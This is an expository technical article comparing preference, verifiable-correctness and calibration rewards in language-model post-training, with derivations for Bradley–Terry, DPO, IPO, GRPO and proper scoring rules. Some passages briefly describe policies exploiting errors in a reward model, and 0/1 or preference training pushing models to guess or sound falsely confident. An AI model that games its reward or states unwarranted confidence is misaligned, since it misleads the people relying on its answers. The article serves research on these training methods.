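# Whether preference, correctness and calibration rewards reduce to one underlying signal

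## The three reward signals and what it would mean to reduce them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pre-training, in which a model learns from text to predict what comes next. The scores, called rewards, can come from several sources. Human raters may choose between two responses, which rewards the model for being preferred. A program may check an answer against a key, which rewards the model for being correct. Or a formula may compare the probability the model gave that its answer was right with whether it was right, which rewards the model for being calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right.

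The training methods built on these rewards have different names and mostly separate literatures, but their mathematics overlaps a good deal, and several derivations turn one reward into another. This raises the question of whether the rewards are three separate signals or one.

### One prompt and what each signal records

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the policy π(y|x) is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each response given the prompt. A reward r(x, y) is a number attached to a response. Training samples responses from the policy, scores them, and changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey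 for statisticians, gives the usual objective as maximizing the average reward over prompts and sampled responses. This objective does not restrict where r comes from.

The running example is a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model from Google, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

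The preference record contains only that choice, which ranks one response above the other without giving a reason. The winning response was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the rater could have chosen it for any of these reasons. If both models had named Zuma, the rater could still have preferred one response.

A verifier, the program or answer key that decides whether an answer is correct, scores each response separately. PRISM has no answer key for this prompt, so suppose we write one that lists Ramaphosa, who held the office when the dataset came out in 2024. The verifier then gives the answer "Zuma" a 0 and the answer "Ramaphosa" a 1, and GPT-4's advice to check recent sources doesn't affect the score.

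For the calibration signal, each model must also state a confidence q, the probability it gives that its own answer is correct. Neither model did so here, so this example assumes 0.7 for Zuma and 0.9 for Ramaphosa.

| | Jacob Zuma | Cyril Ramaphosa, with caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's choice | not chosen | chosen |
| Verifier's mark, c | 0 | 1 |
| Stated confidence, q (supposed) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Brier score, (q − c)² | 0.49 | 0.01 |
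| Log score | 1.20 | 0.11 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome. The log score is −ln q if the answer was right and −ln(1 − q) if it was wrong. Both are penalties, so a calibration reward is one of them with a minus sign, and it takes the verifier's mark as an input. If the first model had given Zuma a probability of only 0.1, its Brier score would have been 0.01, the same as for the confident correct answer. Taken alone, the score rewards a model for estimating accurately how likely it is to be right, regardless of whether it is right.

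### From choices and checks to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a way to get from choices between pairs to a number for each response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, and the central formula is older than any language model. It is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

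P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The log-odds of A winning equal the difference between the scores. If the Ramaphosa response has a score of 2.0 and the Zuma response 0.6, the difference is 1.4 and the predicted chance that a rater picks Ramaphosa is about 0.80. Scores of 102.0 and 100.6 give the same 0.80. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore identify only differences between scores, not their level, and a score of 2.0 by itself does not mean that a response is good.

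The pipeline usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on responses that people wrote. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, typically a copy of a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the raters' actual choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example the penalty is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22, since the rater chose Ramaphosa, and it would have been about 1.6 had the rater chosen Zuma. This is the log score again, applied to a forecast of a rater's choice, which is a different event from an answer's being true. In the last stage the policy trains against the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from where it started:

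maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The coefficient τ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model is an estimate, and a policy that moves far enough from π_ref will produce responses that score well because of errors in that estimate.

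Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does away with the fitted reward model. The policy samples an answer, the verifier checks it, and the reward is

c(x, y) = 1 if the verifier accepts the answer, 0 if it does not.

The average reward is then the share of answers that pass. Many RLVR systems update the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each sampled response's reward with the rewards of the others sampled for the same prompt, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when most attempts fail.

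A verifier's mark is a measurement, just as a rater's preference is. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 cases in which the rule-based checker math-verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about whether a mathematical answer matched the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them. The cases were chosen because the two disagreed, so the figure is not a general error rate for verifiers, but it does show that "correct" in training means "accepted by this checker". The paper also trains one language model with verifiable rewards and then uses that model's comparisons between responses as the reward for another, which is neither RLHF nor RLVR as usually defined. Pipelines can therefore share parts whether or not their reward signals reduce to one another.

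Under a 0/1 reward, a model that is 30% sure of an answer has an expected reward of 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it admits that it does not know, so guessing is the better strategy. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* adds that a lucky guess earns the same reward as careful reasoning. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the work behind that article, training with this kind of reward often degrades calibration and increases the rate of wrong answers in other domains. The paper proposes having the model give a numerical confidence with its answer and rewarding both.

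### Calibration and proper scores

A set of probability statements is calibrated when the probabilities match the frequencies. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard explanation: among answers with a probability of 0.8, about 80% are right. Calibration is a property of the set, so a single answer at 0.9 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. It is also a fairly weak property. A model that gets 60% of its questions right and states 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

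Training needs a number for each answer, and this is what a scoring rule provides. Suppose an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states q. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term vanishes only at q = p. The model therefore does best by reporting the true probability, and any other report is penalized by the square of the error. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected value, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Both the Brier score and the log score are strictly proper. They differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under Brier and 4.6 under the log score; at 0.9999, the Brier penalty has barely changed while the log penalty has doubled. Antunes and colleagues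 train on the sum of both to combine the log score's strong penalty for confident errors with a bounded term that keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. Either score can be rearranged into a weighted average of right-or-wrong decisions at different confidence thresholds, which is one way to get from calibration back to correctness.

The reward 1 − |q − c| is also higher the closer the stated probability q is to the outcome c, but it is not proper. With p = 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 earns 0.52 on average and a report of 1 earns 0.60, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The same arithmetic applies to a 0/1 correctness reward on a question with two options. If the likelier option is right with probability 0.6, a policy that picks it 60% of the time is correct 52% of the time, and one that always picks it is correct 60% of the time. Training on the 0/1 reward therefore pushes the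 policy towards always picking that option. This improves accuracy, but anyone who reads the policy's probabilities as its confidence will find it certain of an answer that is only 60% likely to be right, which is why Antunes and colleagues expect such training to produce overconfidence.

### Almeida's three targets

The three-way division in this form comes from a 2026 talk by Diogo Almeida, who helped develop RLHF and its early product InstructGPT at OpenAI and now runs the company TypeSafe. According to the transcript in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Almeida said that every branch of post-training has its own target: RLHF optimises for human preference, RLVR optimises for "log error rates of pure correctness", and TypeSafe's work aims at calibrated decision-making. When a listener asked whether TypeSafe's work was new or still RLVR, he answered that it was "definitely not RLVR".

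Almeida bases the division on what the model is for. An assistant works with a person, and pleasing that person is part of its job. Software that runs unattended needs correct decisions, along with probabilities that the surrounding program can use to determine when to stop and ask. Almeida also blames preference training for confident errors, because a reward model easily detects visible doubt and penalises it, so the policy learns to sound sure. This mechanism is plausible, but the talk offers little evidence for it beyond anecdote. AI Engineer's written commentary notes some contrary evidence: InstructGPT's developers reported fewer hallucinations than in the GPT-3 model they started from.

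TypeSafe released its first model, Jev, in September 2026. Jev takes in data and a set of typed questions and returns probabilities over the possible answers. The company calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. According to AI Engineer, its stated goal is that answers given a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time. That is calibration only in the weak sense, since a model could achieve it by stating its average success rate every time. The reward presumably requires more, but nobody outside the company can check because, as Antunes and colleagues note, TypeSafe has published neither the architecture nor the method. Almeida also gave no formula for any of the three targets. The division is a claim about what each kind of training aims at, and it leaves open whether one target mathematically contains another.

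### Four senses of reduction

"These two rewards are really the same" can mean at least four things.

Saying that two rewards reduce to one signal can mean that they have the same form, so that a formula rewrites one as the other. It can mean that they have the same optimum, so that the same policy is best under both. It can also mean that computing them requires the same evidence, whether that is a rater's choice, an answer key or the later outcome of an event. Finally, it can mean that they give the same result in actual training, where data is limited, samples are noisy and the optimiser may never reach the optimum.

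A change of scale can separate these senses of reduction. If we replace the 0/1 correctness reward c with +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, the new reward is 2c − 1 and needs the same verifier, so the two rewards are equivalent in form and in the evidence they need. But doubling the reward while keeping the penalty strength τ fixed has the same effect as halving τ, so the best policy under the penalised objective changes.

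A more interesting case comes from an open project by Anthony Maio that imitates Jev, which Antunes and colleagues analyse. The model assigns a probability p_a to each option of a question, samples one option, and receives the reward c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the sampled option was right and 0 if not. This does not look like a Brier score. Yet with the standard policy-gradient update, the average step is

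Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²,

which is half a step down the Brier score summed over the options. Training on this reward and training directly on the Brier score therefore head for the same place.

The direct score and the sampled reward need different evidence. The direct score requires the full label, meaning which option was right, while the sampled reward requires only whether the chosen option was right. Often that is all anyone finds out. For example, a document sent to the wrong department comes back without a note saying where it should have gone. The two also behave differently in training, because sampling adds noise that the direct score avoids. Antunes and colleagues use the direct score to avoid this noise, which they can do because they have full labels.

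Even the shared optimum depends on the update treating the reward as a fixed number at each step and ignoring that p_a appears inside it. Suppose there are two options and one is certainly right. The policy that maximises the average of c_a − p_a gives the right option a probability of only 0.75, because a fully confident policy gets an average reward of exactly zero. The update nevertheless moves that probability towards 1, which is also the optimum under the Brier score. Maio's reward is built from the same right-or-wrong mark that RLVR uses, but it trains the policy to give each answer its actual probability of being right, whereas the mark alone trains it towards the most likely answer. Maio's reward is not TypeSafe's method, which remains unknown.

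## Correctness as a preference without noise

The simplest of the proposed reductions treats a correctness reward as a special case of a preference. Once a verifier has marked the answers to a prompt, any two of them can be compared. A correct answer beats a wrong one, and two answers with the same mark tie. Developers can then use these comparisons as preference labels in methods designed for human choices. The conversion keeps the order of the answers but loses some of the reward's information, and the standard preference model works poorly on the resulting labels.

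### The order a verifier produces

Comparing marks sorts the answers to a prompt into two tiers. Every answer in the upper tier beats every answer in the lower one, and answers within a tier tie. In the South African example, the one-word answer "Ramaphosa" and GPT-4's longer reply are both in the upper tier. "Zuma" and "Napoleon" are both in the lower one, although most people would find "Zuma" the more forgivable mistake.

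The order extends from answers to policies. Suppose a correct answer has utility a and a wrong one has utility b, with a greater than b. A policy that is correct with probability s then has expected utility

a·s + b(1 − s) = b + (a − b)·s

which rises with s whatever the values of a and b. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers correct answers therefore ranks policies by their success rate, and so does the average 0/1 reward. This works only because there are two outcomes. If the policy may also answer "I don't know", the ranking depends on where the utility of that reply falls between a and b, and the order alone does not fix it.

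Human preferences are rarely free of noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the noise in human labels to differences between annotators. In their model, each response has a fixed utility r, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between an annotator's biases for A and B follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the share who pick A is σ(r_A − r_B), which is the Bradley–Terry model. A verifier behaves like a population of annotators who all have the same biases, so they always all choose the correct answer over a wrong one.

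A checker with no noise can still make errors. If it misreads a fraction, it will misread it every time. Collecting more labels from the same checker does not average out such errors, whereas collecting more labels from different people might.

Ties also matter, because a 0/1 reward gives the same score to every policy that is always correct (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*). A policy that repeats one correct proof scores the same as one that produces every correct proof it can. In theory, the KL penalty breaks the tie. As its strength τ shrinks, the best policy approaches the reference policy with the wrong answers removed and the correct ones in their original proportions.

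A limited model may be unable to represent that policy, however. Dymetman built a toy case with 27 three-token sequences and a verifier that accepted the nine whose first and last tokens matched. The trained model could condition each token only on the one before it, so it could not link the first to the last. It gave a single accepted sequence 37% of its probability at τ = 0.5 and 97% at τ = 0.1. Other policies that the same model could represent stayed much closer to the original mix, but they were correct less often, and the reward depended only on correctness.

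### A finite reward for the same order

For any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ)

With a 0/1 reward, this multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/τ), leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales the total to 1. If the reference policy is correct with probability p, the new success rate is

p·e^(1/τ) / (p·e^(1/τ) + 1 − p)

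Dymetman derives the same expression in terms of 1/τ, and many papers write β instead of τ. Suppose the reference policy gets a prompt right 20% of the time and τ = 0.5. The correct answers' weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, which gives 1.48 against 0.80 for the wrong ones, so the success rate rises to about 0.65. Training adds 1/τ to the log-odds of success on every prompt. With the same τ, a prompt that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.985, and one that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.07.

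The best policy is still wrong a third of the time because, beyond that point, the KL penalty grows faster than the reward. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.20 to 0.65 produces a KL divergence of 0.47, for a total of 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.41. A policy that is never wrong has a divergence of at least −ln 0.2, or 1.61, so its total is at most 0.195. At this penalty strength, that is slightly below the reference policy's 0.200.

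Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the optimum depends on the reward and the penalty only through their ratio. The two-tier order only ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whereas the 0/1 reward also has a size, which, relative to the penalty, determines how far the policy should move from the reference to get a correct answer.

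### What happens under Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often raters disagree. If 80% choose A over B, the score gap is ln 4, or about 1.4. If 99% do, it is about 4.6. If everyone does, no finite gap fits, because the model's predicted probability reaches 1 only at an infinite gap. A verifier's labels are always unanimous, so no finite gap fits them either.

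Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out what this does to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a reward model first. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward becomes τ·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract one score from another, so we can put the policy itself into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

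−ln σ(τ·h), where h = ln(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − ln(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))

The quantity h measures how much further apart the two responses are under the trained policy than under the reference. If y_w always wins, the loss keeps falling as h grows, without reaching a minimum. The best policy then gives y_l zero probability for any τ, so the KL penalty does not affect the policy that training approaches. In the worked example, DPO on verified pairs approaches a success rate of 1, while maximizing the KL-regularized reward gives 0.65.

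This problem also affects human data. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose it about half the time, making the data look unanimous. In typical datasets, as Sun and colleagues note, each response appears in only one comparison, so every label is unanimous by default. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected because regularization usually makes its reward model underfit, so the policy trains against finite scores. DPO skips the reward model and loses that protection, although developers can still stop training early.

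Adding noise to the labels could restore the finite reward. A score gap of 1 corresponds to winning σ(1), or 73%, of comparisons. If someone flipped labels at random so that correct answers beat wrong ones only 73% of the time, and settled ties by coin toss, Bradley–Terry would fit a gap of 1 and DPO's optimum would be 0.65 again. The random flips would set the size of the gap without adding any information about the answers.

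### The IPO remedy

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different repair, identity preference optimization (IPO). It maximizes the average probability that the policy's response beats a comparison response, minus the usual KL penalty. DPO in effect uses the log-odds of that probability, which go to infinity as it approaches 1. IPO uses the probability directly, and because it cannot exceed 1, a unanimous label has a bounded effect.

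Their simplest example has two responses, a uniform reference policy, and a rater who always chooses the first. Compared with a response drawn at random, the first wins three quarters of the time, because half the comparisons are with the second response, which it beats, and half are with itself, which count as ties. The second wins a quarter of the time. The best policy then gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.73 at τ = 0.5 and 0.52 at τ = 5. IPO trains on pairs by pulling h towards the fixed target 1/(2τ), whereas DPO's loss would push it up without limit.

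The paper's experiments are small, and none involved a language model. With three possible actions and one comparison for each pair, DPO ended up always choosing the top action at every penalty strength tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. When an action never won a comparison, DPO drove its probability to zero regardless of the penalty strength. These results confirm the algebra but don't show how much the problem matters at scale.

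For verified answers, let m be the share of correct answers among the opponents, and count ties as half a win. A correct answer beats every wrong opponent and ties with every correct one, so its win rate is 1 − m/2. A wrong answer only ties with other wrong ones, so its win rate is (1 − m)/2. The difference is ½ for every m, so the choice of opponents doesn't affect IPO's solution when answers are only correct or wrong. IPO's objective is then half the 0/1 reward plus a constant, and its optimum is the RLVR optimum with τ doubled. Setting τ = 0.25 gives the 0.65 from before. For preferences in general, IPO's solution does depend on the opponents, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the solution's explicit form to study that dependence.

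The reduction is exact in that both objectives share an optimum, but only if the comparisons cover all the responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO's loss controls only the ratio between the two probabilities in a pair, not the probabilities themselves, so with too few constraints, many policies are equally good and the KL penalty fails again. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses and comparisons between only two of them, in which infinitely many policies minimize the loss. A language model has far more possible responses than any dataset can cover, so probability can move to answers that nobody compared, including wrong ones.

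### What a pair leaves out

If two models both answer "Ramaphosa" or both answer "Zuma", the comparison is a tie, and the label does not show whether both were right or both were wrong. Counting the ties doesn't help either, because a policy that is right 5% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time both produce a correct–wrong pair in 9.5% of cases and a tie in the rest. The verifier's marks would distinguish the two policies.

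Preference pairs also don't relate scores on one prompt to scores on another, because they determine only the differences between scores on the same prompt. Raters unanimously prefer a correct drug dose to a wrong one and a correct film date to a wrong one, so both pairs get the same label, although the wrong dose may be far more serious. With a numerical reward, developers can give the drug question a larger weight.

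Comparisons can also pair responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues treat each prompt-response pair as a player in a tournament and find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. They argue that comparisons across prompts should make better training data. A correct answer to one question could then beat a wrong answer to another, which would put both prompts on a common scale, but the scale would still have only two levels. Two wrong answers would tie unless someone judged which did more harm, and that judgment would add a preference that isn't in the answer key.

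Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since choosing the best of several responses depends only on their order. This is true for choosing, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gap between rewards. Rewards of 0 and 1 give the same order as rewards of 0 and 10, but in the worked example the first pair leads to a success rate of 0.65 and the second to a rate of nearly 1.

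### Adding ties to the model

The original Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a draw, so developers who use it on verified answers must discard tied pairs or settle them by coin toss. Statisticians extended the model long ago. In Davidson's version, from 1970, a pair with score gap d has three possible outcomes with these relative weights:

win: e^(d/2)  tie: ν  loss: e^(−d/2)

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 2, two equally good responses tie half the time.

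A tie between two correct answers is evidence that their scores are close, so a reward model fitted with ties included is less likely to score one higher for its length or tone. If we discard the tied pairs, only each answer's comparisons with wrong answers keep their scores close.

But allowing ties only partly solves the problem. Under a verifier, two answers tie exactly when their marks are equal. To make ties certain at d = 0, ν must grow without limit, and to make wins certain between the tiers, d must then grow faster than 2·ln ν. The fitted gap therefore still goes to infinity, as it did without ties. A tie between two correct answers also looks the same as a tie between two wrong ones. Comparing every answer with a fixed reply such as "I don't know" would separate these cases, because correct answers would beat it and wrong ones would lose to it, but each comparison would just repeat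 the verifier's mark.

### How GRPO turns marks into comparisons

RLVR starts from numerical rewards, but GRPO discards much of the same information during the update. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability.

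Consider a group with only two reward values, r_H and r_L, and let ρ be the fraction of responses at the higher one. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, write out the algebra:

mean = ρ·r_H + (1 − ρ)·r_L
standard deviation = (r_H − r_L)·√(ρ(1 − ρ))

A response at the higher value lies (1 − ρ)(r_H − r_L) above the mean, and one at the lower value lies ρ(r_H − r_L) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap r_H − r_L, and the advantages are

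√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower.

For a group of eight responses this gives:

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The table is the same whether a wrong answer has a reward of 0 or −9, because GRPO cancels the size of the reward. He et al. blame this cancellation for an earlier failure to train one model to follow many confidence thresholds. GRPO also treats a group of answers that are all right the same as one where they are all wrong, since neither produces an update. Pairs likewise lose both the size of the reward and the difference between all right and all wrong.

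The resemblance extends to the gradients. Write g(y) for the gradient of ln π(y), the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. Averaging advantage times g over the group gives

√(ρ(1 − ρ)) · (average g of the correct responses − average g of the wrong ones)

The difference in parentheses equals the average of g(correct) − g(wrong) over every correct–wrong pair in the group. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) compares this with DPO's gradient, which consists of the same pairwise differences with different positive weights. A pair's weight in DPO shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two responses, while in GRPO it depends on the group's success rate. The proof leaves out clipping, GRPO's cap on the size of each update.

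*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) showed that GRPO with 0/1 rewards is a weighted contrast between correct and wrong samples, but did not mention DPO. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) later made the connection to DPO explicit.

The subtitle is rather too strong, because the pairwise form is not special to GRPO. Because g averages to zero over all the responses a policy might give, the plain gradient of the success rate s is s(1 − s) times the difference between the average g of correct responses and that of wrong ones. Any policy gradient on a 0/1 mark is a comparison in this sense. The methods differ in how they weight the pairs and where the responses come from. GRPO samples new responses from the current policy, while DPO normally uses a fixed dataset.

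The weights can greatly change where training ends. Mroueh analyzed an idealized version of GRPO that solves its KL-regularized objective exactly in each round and then recomputes the advantages. The success rate after a round follows the formula from the worked example, except that the reward gap is 1/√(s(1 − s)) instead of 1, where s is the previous round's success rate. Starting from 0.2 with τ = 0.5, the gap is 2.5 and the success rate reaches 0.97 after one round. The gap then rises to 6.3, and the success rate passes 0.9999 after the second round. With the plain 0/1 reward, it would have stopped at 0.65. As a group's answers approach unanimity, the standard deviation of their rewards shrinks, so the normalized reward gap grows and the KL penalty matters less. Unanimous labels have a similar effect on DPO, although GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator,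 which keeps the gap finite.

Actual training is much slower. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a penalty strength of τ = 0.1. The success rate on the 1,319 test questions, measured with 50 samples for each, rose from 21% to 37.5%. At that strength, the idealized recursion would bring the success rate close to 1 on almost any question the model ever answered correctly. This happened on some questions, while the rate oscillated on others. It hardly changed on questions the model had never solved, as the formula predicts. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors. The formula seems to describe the direction of training better than its result after a limited run.

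Wu and colleagues tested the comparison view by reducing GRPO's group to two responses. A correct–wrong pair then has advantages of +1 and −1, whatever the size of the reward, and a tied pair has 0. Over many pairs, a correct response has an average advantage of 1 − s and a wrong one −s, where s is the probability that a sampled response is correct. These averages equal the 0/1 reward minus its mean, so comparing the policy's own samples recovers the ordinary RLVR update, even though a tie doesn't show whether both answers were right or both were wrong. By the usual reasoning, groups of two should work badly because two samples give a very poor estimate of the average reward.

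Across several models trained on maths problems and tested on five benchmarks, training with groups of two responses retained 98.1% of the average performance of training with groups of 16. It used 12.5% of the sampled responses and 21% of the training time. Some individual differences were larger than the average suggests. One model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 46.8% of the problems in AIME 2025, a US maths competition, at least once in 32 attempts after training with pairs, against 56.4% after training with groups of 16. On other benchmarks and models, pairs did slightly better. The result supports the idea that most of GRPO's benefit comes from the contrast between right and wrong responses, at least for maths problems with checkable answers.

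### Training preference methods on verified pairs

The reduction lets developers use preference methods wherever they have a verifier. They sample two answers, check them, and give the pair to DPO with the correct one marked as preferred. This requires no human raters or reward model, and the existing software works unchanged.

Matrenok and colleagues did this in November 2026 with two models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained on problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, and tested on AIME 2026, which is harder and came out after both models. DPO improved both models mostly when they had only a few attempts at each problem, and their advantage over the untrained models shrank with more attempts. This suggests that training mainly concentrated probability on solutions the models could already find.

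They also tested a version of DPO that aims at pass@2, the probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds. It differs from ordinary DPO only in that it sets τ separately for each prompt, larger for easy prompts and smaller for hard ones. For a KL-regularized reward with a base τ of 0.5, their equations imply that this change would raise the success probability on a hard prompt from 0.01 to 0.20, compared with 0.07 under the plain reward. A prompt that starts at 0.9 would reach 0.92 instead of 0.985. On AIME 2026, the modified DPO overtook ordinary DPO for both models as the number of attempts grew.

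DPO on unanimous labels has no finite optimum, so the modified version cannot converge to these values. But τ still matters in a run of limited length, because the gradient from a pair fades once τ·h is large, which happens sooner with a larger τ. To set τ for each prompt, Matrenok and colleagues first sample answers from the untrained model and count how many are correct. They need the verifier's marks for this count, because the pairs alone cannot show whether the model nearly always solves a prompt or nearly always fails it.

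## A scoring rule as correctness averaged over thresholds

A verifier can mark "Ramaphosa" as correct, but it can't mark "I am 70% sure it is Ramaphosa" as right or wrong, because a claim of 70% allows for both outcomes. To reduce calibration to correctness, we need a way to turn a probability into decisions that can be right or wrong.

Marking sampled answers for correctness favours exaggerated probabilities. Suppose a model that gives an event probability q answers "yes" with probability q and "no" otherwise, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average mark is q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. This is the linear score, which is the same as the reward 1 − |q − c| from the first section. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses it as an example of a rule that is not proper. If the event's true probability is 0.7, a report of 1 earns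 0.12 more on average than an honest one. With several options, the average mark is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely one.

### A bet at every threshold

The reading that works replaces the random answer with a range of decisions, one for each threshold t between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. At each threshold, suppose we offer the forecaster a ticket that costs 2t and pays 2 if the event happens, for a net payoff of 2(a − t). A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to gain 2(q − t) from a ticket, so they buy every ticket with t below q and decline the rest. Buying turns out to be the right decision at every threshold if the event happens, and declining does if it doesn't.

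Adding up the payoffs of the tickets bought gives

∫₀^q 2(a − t) dt = 2qa − q²

and because a is 0 or 1, a² = a, so

a − (q − a)² = a − q² + 2qa − a² = 2qa − q².

The total payoff is therefore the correctness mark minus the Brier score.

If q = 0.7 and the event happens, the forecaster earns 1.4 − 0.49 = 0.91. Someone who knew the outcome would have bought every ticket and earned 1, so the forecaster falls short by 0.09 because they declined the tickets priced between 0.7 and 1. If the event does not happen, the forecaster loses 0.49 on the tickets priced below 0.7, while someone who knew the outcome would have bought nothing. In both cases the shortfall is the Brier score, which adds up the wrong decisions across all thresholds and weights each one by the money lost or forgone.

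Exaggerating no longer raises the expected payoff. If the true probability is p, a report of q earns 2pq − q² on average, which equals p² − (q − p)² and is highest when q = p. With p = 0.7, an honest report earns 0.49 on average and a report of 1 earns 0.40. Reporting 1 adds the tickets priced between 0.7 and 1, which together lose 0.09 on average. A report of 0.5 earns 0.45 because it misses the profitable tickets priced between 0.5 and 0.7.

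### The mixture theorem

The bet at each threshold t can have its own weight w(t), as long as no weight is negative. An honest report is still optimal, because the weights change the sizes of the bets but never turn a profitable bet into a losing one. Any such weighted average of threshold decisions is therefore a proper scoring rule.

The converse also holds, and for smooth rules the proof is short. Suppose a rule pays R₁(q) if the event happens and R₀(q) if it doesn't. The expected reward is p·R₁(q) + (1 − p)·R₀(q). For honesty to be optimal at every p, the slope of this expression must be zero at q = p:

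p·R₁′(p) + (1 − p)·R₀′(p) = 0, so R₁′(p)/(1 − p) = −R₀′(p)/p.

If we call the common value 2w(p), then R₁′(t) = 2(1 − t)w(t) and R₀′(t) = −2t·w(t), which are the payoffs of the weighted bet at t. Integrating up to q recovers the rule, apart from a constant for each outcome. The weight cannot be negative, because an honest report would then have a lower expected score than nearby reports. The linear score does not meet the requirement that the two sides be equal, because its slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere and the sides agree only at p = ½.

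Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, credit Shuford and colleagues (1966) with the first integral of this kind, which tied scoring rules to the utility of decisions, and Schervish (1989) with the full characterization as a mixture of cost-weighted errors. In between, Savage (1971) described the same family through a convex function φ. As Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, write it, the penalty is

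S(q, a) = φ(a) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(a − q),

the gap at a between φ and its tangent line at q. The two descriptions match when the weight w(t) is half the curvature φ″(t). With φ(t) = t² the weight is 1 everywhere and S is the Brier score. With φ(t) = t·ln t + (1 − t)·ln(1 − t), the weight is 1/(2t(1 − t)) and S is the log score. As a check, the log penalty for an event that happens is ∫ 2(1 − t)/(2t(1 − t)) dt from q to 1, which is −ln q.

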